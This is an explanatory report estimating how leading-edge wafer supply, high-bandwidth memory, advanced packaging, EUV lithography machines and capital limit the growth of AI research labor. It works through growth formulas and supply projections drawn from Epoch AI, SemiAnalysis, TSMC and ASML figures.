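# Chip fabrication, electricity and capital limits on the growth of AI research labor

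## Converting chips, power and money into research labor

AI research labor is the research work that AI systems do, such as reading papers, writing code, running simulations and drafting proofs. It grows with the number of chips available to run the models and the useful work each chip yields, whereas human research labor grows only as fast as universities and firms can train and hire people. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs a processor, memory and electricity while it works, and somebody has to pay for them. For a model of given quality, the supply of these inputs therefore limits how much research AI systems can do in a year.

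### Counting AI research labor

The natural unit is the researcher-equivalent: the amount of AI work that does what one human researcher would do in the same time. It counts output, not copies or speed. A system that works thirty times as fast as a person but wastes nine tenths of its effort counts as three researchers. If N is the number of researcher-equivalents at work, then

N = C × s × e

Here C is installed inference compute (the computing capacity that runs trained models), s is the share of it used for research, and e is the research work done per unit of compute. With invented numbers, 10 million units of compute, a research share of 2% and half a researcher's work per unit would give 100,000 researcher-equivalents.

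The share s covers only part of an AI company's research budget. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half to serve users. But the research half includes training runs and experiments, which occupy chips without adding AI researchers. The efficiency term e is even harder to estimate because it requires judging what a human would have produced.

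A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so 2x means that it doubles. Since N is a product, its growth factor is the product of the other three:

g(N) = g(C) × g(s) × g(e)

If compute doubles, the research share rises by half, and efficiency triples, research labor grows 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9x. A shortage that cuts the growth of compute from 3x to 1.5x halves the growth factor of research labor, regardless of how the other two terms change. Holding s and e fixed isolates the effect of a limit on wafers, memory, electricity or capital, because g(N) then equals g(C). This is an accounting device, not a forecast, since both s and e will change.

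Growth factors are easier to compare when converted into the time a tenfold increase takes. A quantity that multiplies by g each year grows by a factor of g^t in t years, so it increases tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Years to tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 5.7 |
| 2x | 12 months | 3.3 |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 2.1 |
| 4x | 6 months | 1.7 |

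Raising annual growth from 1.5x to 2x brings the tenfold increase forward by more than two years, while raising it from 3x to 4x brings it forward by only about five months. Loosening a physical limit therefore saves the most time when growth is slow.

### An estimate of 25x a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They informally define AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to make an equivalent contribution. They then ask how fast it would grow if current trends held until AI effort matched human effort.

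MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply growth in inference compute, "very roughly" 2.5x a year, by growth in inference efficiency, 10x a year, to get 25x. Inference efficiency rises as the cost of running a model of given ability falls. As evidence for the 10x figure, they note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, while by early 2025 a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. They add a rule of thumb that doubling the effective compute used to train a model roughly halves the cost of running a model at an established level of ability. Effective training compute has grown by over 10x a year, from about 4.5x in raw computation and 3x in better algorithms. Including improvements made after the main training run, which Anthropic informally put at 3x a year, would raise the 25x total to 75x.

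"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. At 4% a year, it would take 59 years to grow tenfold, while AI cognitive labor growing 25x a year would take under nine months. The paper's claim that AI cognitive labor grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labor compares annual percentage increases, about 2,400% against roughly 4%. The effect on total research labor depends on how much of it AI already supplies. Suppose AI and humans each supply one unit. A year later AI supplies 25 units and humans 1.04, so the total has grown 13x. If only compute grew and efficiency stood still, AI would supply 2.5 units and the total would grow 1.8x, to 3.54 units, which is still far faster than human science has experienced.

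The efficiency component of the 25x estimate is weaker than the training component, because prices include the seller's margin and the cost of matching a 2022 model on a knowledge test may fall faster than the cost of doing research at the frontier. The training trend is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x a year for the growth of frontier training compute over 2022–2024. They think 25x is probably too low, because developers can use the same gains to build smarter models instead of running more copies, and a given number of smarter systems will often achieve far more than twice as many at the original capability level. They also expect some slowing, with effective training compute growing about 5x a year over the following decade.

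In their calculation, slower chip supply lowers the 2.5x directly. It also lowers the 10x, because part of the efficiency gain comes from larger training runs, which need chips too. Holding e fixed therefore understates the effect of a chip shortage.

### From wafer to paid-for server

An AI chip goes through many steps before it can be used, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) stresses that output grows only as fast as the slowest step.

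Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly every leading AI chip, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Each generation of its manufacturing methods is called a process node, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, and smaller numbers mean denser transistors. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for this. The wafer is then cut into processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

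SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. They stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor so that data moves quickly. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC then joins processor dies and memory stacks on one silicon base, a step called advanced packaging (TSMC's version is CoWoS).

Server makers mount the packages on boards with networking and cooling, and operators install the servers in a data center. Electricity comes from the public grid or from on-site generators, an arrangement called behind-the-meter power. The money comes from revenue, debt or new equity. Most of it goes to long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, and so counts as capital expenditure, or capex. Each step has its own lead time, the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it.

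If there are enough wafers for ten million chips but only enough memory for six million, the industry ships six million, and extra wafers don't help because memory is the binding constraint. In late 2025, Epoch AI thought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint.

Comparing a shortage of wafers with a shortage of gigawatts or dollars requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The prices and power ratings in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* then allow a rough conversion to dollars and watts. An H100 costs about $25,000 and draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's later B300 costs about $43,000 and draws up to 1,400 watts, but it does the arithmetic of 2.5 H100s, so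 each H100-equivalent costs about $17,000 and draws up to about 550 watts.

These figures cover the chip alone. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the power of its chips, because of servers, networking and cooling. A site drawing one gigawatt in total would then support around 700,000 H100-equivalents if filled with H100s, or around 900,000 if filled with B300s. Companies often quote IT capacity instead, which counts the power servers can draw but excludes cooling and conversion losses, so a site with one gigawatt of IT capacity is larger than one that draws one gigawatt in total.

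### Stock and flow

Factories add to a stock of chips that already exists. The stock is everything installed at a given date, and the flow is what the industry adds in a year. If K(t) is the stock at the start of year t, F(t) the flow during that year and d the fraction of old chips that owners retire, then

K(t+1) = (1 − d) × K(t) + F(t)

Dividing by K(t) gives the stock's growth factor, 1 − d + F(t)/K(t). If the flow stays constant while the stock rises, the growth factor falls. Suppose the stock starts at 20 million units, with a flow of 20 million a year and no retirements. The stock grows to 40, 60, 80 and 100 million, and the growth factor falls from 2x to 1.5x, 1.33x and 1.25x, even though the factories run at full output throughout. If 10% of chips retired each year, the stock would also approach a ceiling of F/d, or 200 million.

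For the stock to grow by a constant factor each year, the flow must grow by the same factor. If s and e are fixed, an industry that wants research labor to double every year must therefore double its annual output every year. When the flow stops growing, the stock still rises for some years because the existing factories keep adding to it.

Recent growth fits the equation closely. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's January 2026 dataset add up to sales of about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and a stock of about 6.9 million at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts newly installed compute in 2025 at 2.7 times the 2024 amount, or about 14.3 million. Adding this to the 2024 stock gives roughly 21 million, 3.1 times the stock a year earlier, which is close to Epoch AI's own estimate that the stock tripled.

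That sum ignores retirements, as Epoch AI does, because recent shipments far outnumber old ones. This simplification is reasonable while growth stays fast. If the flow grows 2.5x a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the stock and the latest two years' chips 84%. Retiring 10% of old chips annually would make the stock about 6% smaller and leave its long-run growth factor unchanged. Under a constant flow, the same retirement rate would have a much larger effect, because it produces the ceiling of 200 million.

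### The world's AI compute in 2026

Published totals differ mainly by date. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites Stanford University's AI Index 2026 for a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, compared with the 21 million above. It also reports 29.6 gigawatts of AI data center power, of which the chips themselves used 11.8. The lower total comes with the same growth rate, 3.3x a year, as Epoch AI's January dataset, which was still incomplete for the last quarter of 2025. The missing data probably explains most of the gap.

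Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has the most recent growth estimates, from November 2026. Counting all chips sold up to each date, it estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x. Agentic inference means running models on long tasks with many steps, as an AI doing research would work. The January dataset sums to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so growth of 2.6x implies about 33 million by mid-2026. This total is an extrapolation across two editions of the data, and Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips mostly run about 1.5x either way. It also includes chips that had been delivered but not yet installed. If installation takes a quarter, about 26 million were running.

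The 2.6x and 4.6x figures differ because they measure different things. The H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic. The agentic measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has about 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds around 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That workload depends heavily on memory capacity and bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second), and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have far more of both. In mid-2026, they supplied about 73% of the world's agentic capacity but only half of its peak arithmetic.

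In the formula for N, the better memory counts as a rise in e if C is measured in H100-equivalents, and as part of the rise in C if C is measured in agentic capacity. The rise in e would be a factor of 4.6/2.6, or about 1.8x in the year. N is the same either way, but with H100-equivalents, holding e fixed leaves out a real improvement in the hardware. The agentic index is less tested, however. It models what the hardware could do without accounting for the maturity of the software, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. The index's 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, not these modeling choices.

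Neither figure separates inference from training. Most AI chips can do both, so the growth of the whole stock approximates the growth of C as long as the split between the two uses stays about the same.

Quarterly additions of compute give some guidance about how the total stock will grow. Epoch AI finds that these additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. They grew roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia sold H100s to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT. The older figure of 3.3x a year, with a 90% range of 2.7x to 4.1x, comes from a trend line that starts in 2022 and so combines that surge with the slower growth since. A tenfold increase takes 1.9 years at 3.3x a year and 2.5 years at 2.5x. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between products, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation,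 Rubin, by the end of July 2026. Growth in agentic capacity is likely to slow too. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the stock. Moving from the GB300 to Rubin should increase agentic capacity per chip by about 2.2x, compared with 8x from the H200 to the GB300.

Shipments of computing power grow partly through more chips, which take more wafers if chip size stays the same, and partly through more powerful ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest of the increase.

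## Leading-edge wafers, new fabs and chip packaging

TSMC makes most AI processors on its 5 nm and 3 nm production lines, which also make the main chips for phones and PCs. These lines and the newer 2 nm node are the leading edge of chip manufacturing. The supply of AI chips therefore depends on how many leading-edge wafers TSMC can make and how many it sells to AI customers.

### From wafer to processor

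A fab (a chip factory) builds a circuit in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it through a stencil-like mask, and add or remove material to match the pattern. Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a 3 nm wafer has about 70 such layers, of which about 20 need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

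The machine exposes an area of 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, so a single die can't be larger than 858 square millimeters. A wafer 300 millimeters across has room for about 60 whole dies of that size, but not all of them work. The share that do is the yield. It falls as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random with density D, the share of dies of area A without any defect is

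yield = e^(−A × D)

At a hypothetical density of 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 42% of the largest dies would be flawless, or about 25 per wafer. Halving the density would raise the yield to 65%, or 39 flawless dies per wafer. In practice, designers rescue many flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts.

The good dies then go to advanced packaging, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between processors and HBM. Epoch AI assumes that designers use logic wafers (those that carry processors) about 12 weeks before they sell the finished chips, and use packaging and HBM about 8 weeks before.

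### The wafer bill for one gigawatt

According to Patel, filling one gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 DRAM wafers. His firm, SemiAnalysis, sells such estimates and keeps its detailed models behind a paywall, so outsiders can't easily check the numbers.

Figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) allow a partial check. They imply about six Rubin GPUs (Nvidia's AI processors) per 3 nm wafer. At that ratio, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 GPUs, and each could draw just under 3 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. That is plausible, since Nvidia's earlier B300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts on its own. But the article also comes from SemiAnalysis, so this isn't independent confirmation.

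Six GPUs per wafer is far fewer than would fit. Each Rubin GPU has two large dies, so a wafer with room for 60 dies could supply at most 30 GPUs. Defects explain part of the difference, and much of the rest is probably because the CPUs and networking chips that surround the GPUs also use 3 nm wafers.

Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, and smartphones to use 437,000 of the remaining wafers. That implies total output of at least 1.1 million wafers, with at least 650,000 for AI. If all the AI wafers went into Rubin systems, those systems would use about 12 gigawatts of power. In practice, some of the wafers go to Google and Amazon chips, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are made on the 5 nm family, add to the total power use.

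### Ways to get more wafers

The fastest way to get more wafers for AI chips is to outbid phone and PC makers. If an AI chip already has a working design for the node, TSMC can make it on wafers that a phone company gives up, and the extra processors can arrive in well under a year. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving 5% of the 2026 smartphone wafers at 3 nm to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more TPU v7s. Moving 25% would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. They expected expensive memory to raise phone prices and weaken sales, which would free some of these wafers.

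Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı* reports that high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, rose from 57% to 68% of TSMC's revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 30% to 21%. Since total revenue grew 41% in dollars, smartphone revenue barely changed and high-performance computing revenue grew by about 68%. AI customers therefore accounted for most of TSMC's revenue growth. The shift in wafer volume may have been larger or smaller, because prices differ between nodes and customers.

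TSMC can also convert production lines. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to support 3 nm. Conversion probably takes months rather than years, since the building and many of the machines already exist. But it removes 5 nm capacity that Blackwell still needs, so some of the gain in 3 nm wafers for AI is offset by a loss of 5 nm wafers for AI.

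Raising yield and running existing lines harder can increase output immediately, but only by a limited amount. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to push its 3 nm lines beyond their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some process steps to other fabs. TSMC's total wafer shipments rose about 10% in the third quarter, to 4.476 million, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). That total includes older nodes, and some of the increase came from new 2 nm lines.

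Larger gains need new fabs, which take two to three years to build. The immediate shortage is of cleanrooms, the filtered halls that house the machines, so buying more machines doesn't help until the buildings are ready. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei as saying in January 2026 that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He expected the main effect in 2028 and 2029.

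### The one-time gain from reallocation

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. By late 2025, they were using nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The supply of logic wafers was therefore less of a constraint than memory, because the four companies could outbid other customers for wafers without waiting for new fabs.

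AI's supply of leading-edge wafers equals total output times AI's share of it, so the supply's growth factor is the product of the growth factors of output and share. Suppose that total output grows 1.25x a year and AI's share doubles annually for three years, from 11% to 88%. AI's wafer supply would then grow 2.5x a year. In the fourth year, the share could rise only from 88% to 100%, so supply would grow at most 1.4x. After that, AI would already have all the wafers, and its supply could grow only as fast as total output, at 1.25x a year.

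New capacity explains little of the recent growth in compute. On the July 2026 call, an analyst cited TSMC figures showing that 3 nm and 5 nm capacity would grow 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Newly installed AI compute grew 2.7x in 2025. The remaining factor of about 2.2 (2.7 divided by 1.25) must have come mostly from AI's larger share of the wafers and more computing power per wafer. Epoch AI gives only a single share for two years, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

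The shift accelerated in 2026, when all the main AI chip families began moving to 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI's share of 3 nm output will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. These percentages aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 11%, because they exclude 5 nm and include the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers. Part of the rise comes from AI designers leaving 5 nm. If AI's share reaches 86%, taking the rest of 3 nm output would increase AI's supply of 3 nm wafers by only 16%.

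Patel goes further and says phone and PC makers have no more capacity to give up. That seems too strong for 2026, when his own firm still expects smartphones and CPUs to use about 40% of 3 nm wafers. Phone makers are also moving to 2 nm, where AI chip designers could again compete with them for wafers.

### TSMC's expansion

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October TSMC kept its 2026 capex budget at $60–64 billion while raising its sales growth forecast for that year to 44%. The midpoint of the budget is about 50% above the $41 billion TSMC spent in 2025. Capacity will grow by less than spending because toolmakers have raised their prices. TSMC also allocates only 70–80% of the budget to advanced processes, with the rest going to packaging, testing, masks and older types of chip.

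The company is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. The total includes packaging plants. TSMC normally stops adding capacity once a node reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) gives the following dates from the October earnings call:

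| New 3 nm fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan fab in October 2026 and plans to start production there 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That would be faster than the usual two to three years, although planning and site work may have started earlier. Fabs also take time to reach full output after they open, so the plants due in 2027 will contribute more in 2028.

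TSMC expects capacity for its 2 nm family to more than double in 2027, though from a small base. The node supplied 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second. It will mainly serve phone chips at first, so its initial effect on AI may be indirect, as phone makers leave 3 nm and free capacity there.

These plans still fall short of demand. In July, an analyst suggested that demand for chips at 3 nm and below exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip along the way.

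### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that could make leading-edge processors for outside customers at scale, and both have gained some business from TSMC's shortage. As of March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported that Samsung had won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which Tesla was also developing with TSMC, and had entered Nvidia's data center supply chain. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, reports that Samsung has solved its yield problems at 5 nm and 4 nm. The US government backs Intel, whose clearest progress in AI so far is in packaging. Google and Amazon are adopting its EMIB technology for their chips to varying degrees.

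These gains don't yet amount to a large second source of wafers. A designer can't send a TSMC design to another fab without changes, because each process has its own rules and the design needs new test chips. On the July call, Wei said that choosing a process, testing it, preparing capacity and reaching high volume takes about five years. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Stratechery also says that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. Before 2029, Samsung and Intel can therefore help mainly with chips whose designs are already well advanced.

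Elon Musk's planned Terafab could become another source of supply. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity there, provided that TSMC runs the fab. The parties haven't agreed on terms, so the project doesn't yet count as additional supply.

### Why foundries expand cautiously

A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, has to pay for a fab years before it knows how many chips customers will buy. Nearly all its costs come from buildings and machines. If a fab costs $20 billion and the owner spreads the cost over five years, the annual charge is $4 billion whether the fab runs full or half empty. If demand falls, the spare capacity also pushes down prices.

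TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as spending on AI data centers took off after the release of ChatGPT. That low investment helps explain the shortage of 2026. When Wei announced the 2026 budget, then $52–56 billion, he said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real and that a mistake would be a disaster.

Customers' forecasts can add up to more chips than the market will need, because several AI companies may each plan to win the same market. Wei made this point in July, when he said of the forecasts that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centers itself, including their buildings and server racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

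Stratechery argues that this caution is rational for TSMC but costly for its customers, who lose revenue when they can't get enough chips. In this view, TSMC will take more risk only if it fears losing business to a competitor. The October plans partly support this argument, since Wei presented the expansion as a refusal to leave opportunities to others. But Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that Wei said the same month that TSMC was still being prudent in planning for 2027, because expensive components and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer markets.

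AI demand could also weaken. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) warned that a slowdown in spending would quickly affect chipmakers, whether from higher funding costs or from AI labs slowing the development of new models.

### The packaging shortage

Packaging was the tightest step between late 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, so additional processor dies would have had to wait to be packaged. TSMC expanded its packaging lines through 2025, and the four designers' share fell to roughly 80–85%, even though they bought more chips. The remaining share overstates the slack because it includes other customers' use as well as idle capacity. But Epoch AI puts the chance that the four designers' demand exceeded supply over the whole of 2025 at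 about zero.

The packaging shortage eased within about a year because packaging is much simpler than making a leading-edge wafer, and its equipment arrives sooner. TSMC has also sent some CoWoS work to packaging specialists such as ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s for China. As packaging became easier to get, memory replaced it as the component in shortest supply.

Chiam and colleagues still described CoWoS as "tight but easing" in March 2026, but by July Wei was saying that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. In October, demand still exceeded supply despite large annual increases in capacity.

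One reason is that packages are getting larger. TSMC already produces packages 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die and plans versions 14 times that maximum for 2028, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). By area alone, a 300-millimeter wafer could hold at most 15 current packages but only five of the larger ones. Each larger package would do more computing, so total output wouldn't fall in proportion, but the number of chips sold would be a poor guide to how much packaging capacity the industry needs.

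Wei welcomed Intel's EMIB packaging as a way to relieve the shortage, because a customer that gets its chips packaged elsewhere can buy more TSMC wafers. Packaging can become the bottleneck again whenever chip output jumps, but suppliers can expand packaging capacity faster than they can build fabs.

### How fast AI wafer supply can grow

A rough way to convert TSMC's capex into capacity is to assume that each dollar buys the same amount of capacity two years later. If leading-edge capacity is indexed to 100 in 2025 and grew 25% that year, the roughly $30 billion spent in 2023 added 20 units. Forecasts for 2027 capex range from an analyst consensus of $75 billion to UBS's $90 billion.

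| Year | Capex two years earlier | Capacity | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | 120 | 1.20x |
| 2027 | $41 billion | 147 | 1.23x |
| 2028 | $62 billion (budget midpoint) | 189 | 1.28x |
| 2029 | $75–90 billion (forecast) | 239–249 | 1.26x–1.32x |

Spending triples in the high case, but capacity growth rises only from 1.20x to 1.32x because the new capacity is added to a larger base. Higher tool prices and more expensive nodes would lower these figures, while better productivity and line conversions would raise them. When an analyst asked in July whether TSMC's earlier capacity growth rates still held, Wei said growth was now "bigger".

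AI's wafer supply will grow faster than this while AI is still gaining share. A rise from 60% to 86% of 3 nm output would multiply AI's 3 nm wafers by 1.43 in 2027 even without new capacity. If 3 nm capacity also grew 25%, the factor would be 1.8. The increase across all nodes should be smaller, because some AI chips are leaving 5 nm. In January, TSMC forecast that its AI revenue would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year over five years, and in July Wei said the outlook had become stronger. Revenue growth also reflects price changes, but the forecast points to a similar range.

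A reasonable estimate is therefore that AI wafer supply will grow 1.4x to 1.8x a year through 2027 and 1.25x to 1.5x a year from 2028. The lower end of the later range assumes that AI gains no further share of wafers. The upper end requires AI to displace phone chips at 2 nm, or TSMC and its competitors to expand faster than in the model. To keep AI compute sales growing 2.5x a year, computing power per wafer would have to grow 1.4x to 1.8x a year through 2027 and 1.7x to 2x a year after that.

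## The supply of EUV lithography machines

Every new leading-edge fab needs EUV lithography machines from ASML. Chipmakers use them to make both processors and DRAM, so the suppliers of an AI chip's two main components compete for the same machines. Patel expects other bottlenecks to matter more in 2026 and 2027, but thinks EUV machines will set the limit on AI computing from 2028 or 2029.

### How an EUV machine works

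The four main parts of an EUV machine are a light source, a set of mirrors and two moving stages. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, supplies the light source, which releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.

Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with curved mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each machine by Patel's count. Each mirror has a stack of extremely thin layers, and a small defect or an error in the curve can spoil the image. Even 60 machines a year need only about a thousand mirrors, so making them is closer to a craft than to mass production.

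One stage holds the mask and the other holds the wafer. During an exposure they move in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times gravity, then stop and shift to the next area of the wafer. Successive layers must line up to within about 3 nanometers. Because the parts' errors add up, most parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometer.

### Why output is hard to raise

Each of the four parts has its own supply chain, and a machine can't ship until all of them are ready. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it, which takes many months.

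The work also depends on a few specialists, and the shortage is of their particular skills rather than of staff in general. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on EUV optics, and neither Zeiss nor its suppliers can quickly train more. ASML itself has over 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

Patel says that each company in the supply chain plans for a little less AI demand than its customer does, so the suppliers furthest from the AI labs expand the least. ASML's *Financial performance* is consistent with this. It shows that the company's spending on property, plant and equipment fell from €2.07 billion in 2024 to €1.57 billion in 2025, while it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders.

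ASML broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, but CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase won't be complete until 2029. Any increase in production before then has to come from existing sites and suppliers.

### Machines per gigawatt

Patel's calculation starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. A wafer passes through an EUV machine once for each EUV exposure. The 55,000 wafers at 3 nm need about 20 passes each, or 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies around five passes per DRAM wafer.

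Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so one machine makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 machines, which he rounds up to 3.5. So 3.5 machines can make the chips for one new gigawatt every year.

He estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. He expects ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030, for a total of around 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year if they all made AI chips. That ceiling applies to 2031, the first full year with the whole fleet, because machines that arrive late in 2030 will produce little that year. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week by 2030 would take about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts.

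EUV machines cost little compared with the data centers they supply. Each costs $300–400 million, so the 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt's worth of AI chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center capacity costs roughly $50 billion. The machines also last ten years or more, which lowers their cost per gigawatt further. AI companies could therefore afford to pay ASML much more to expand. But adding 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion annually, so capital could become the limit before the supply of EUV machines does.

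### Growth before and after AI uses every machine

The 200-gigawatt ceiling leaves room for several years of fast growth. Patel puts new data center capacity in the United States at about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making the chips for that capacity would occupy 70 machines, or about a quarter of the existing fleet. Reaching 200 gigawatts by 2030 would mean growth of 1.8x a year. Over that period, the fleet would grow about 2.5x and AI's share of it would grow about fourfold. The United States isn't the whole market, so AI's share is already higher than a quarter and can grow less than fourfold.

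As with wafers, the increase in share can happen only once. After that, production can grow only as fast as the fleet, unless the machines get faster or chipmakers return to older nodes that need no EUV. Adding 100 machines to a fleet of 600 raises capacity by 16–17%, and adding another 100 raises it by 14%. At 1.17x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 15 years, compared with four years at 1.8x.

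These rates describe annual chip production, and the installed stock would grow faster for some years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Patel's numbers, projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 gigawatts by 2031. Annual growth falls from 2.2x to 1.25x over that period, mainly because EUV machines are in short supply. At that final rate, the world would add about 74 gigawatts in the last year, well below Patel's ceiling. The forecast therefore assumes either that other industries keep most of the machines or that other components run short too.

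### How many machines ASML can ship

ASML sold 42 standard EUV machines in 2024 and 44 in 2025. On its July 2026 investor call, ASML (2026) said it expected to ship about 65 that year. It planned to raise capacity by around 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. These increases would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Patel's figure for 2026 was slightly high, but ASML could pass his 2030 figure in 2028.

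The table below starts with 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range. It assumes that ASML meets both targets and then ships 110 machines a year, and that nobody retires old ones.

| Year | New machines | Fleet at end of year | Growth of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 21% |
| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 17% |
| 2031 | 110 | 865 | 15% |

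A fleet of 755 EUV machines would raise Patel's ceiling only from 200 to about 216 gigawatts. The fleet grows about 25% a year while ASML is expanding, but that growth slows as soon as shipments level off. To keep the fleet growing 25% a year, ASML would have to ship about 134 machines in 2029 and 167 in 2030.

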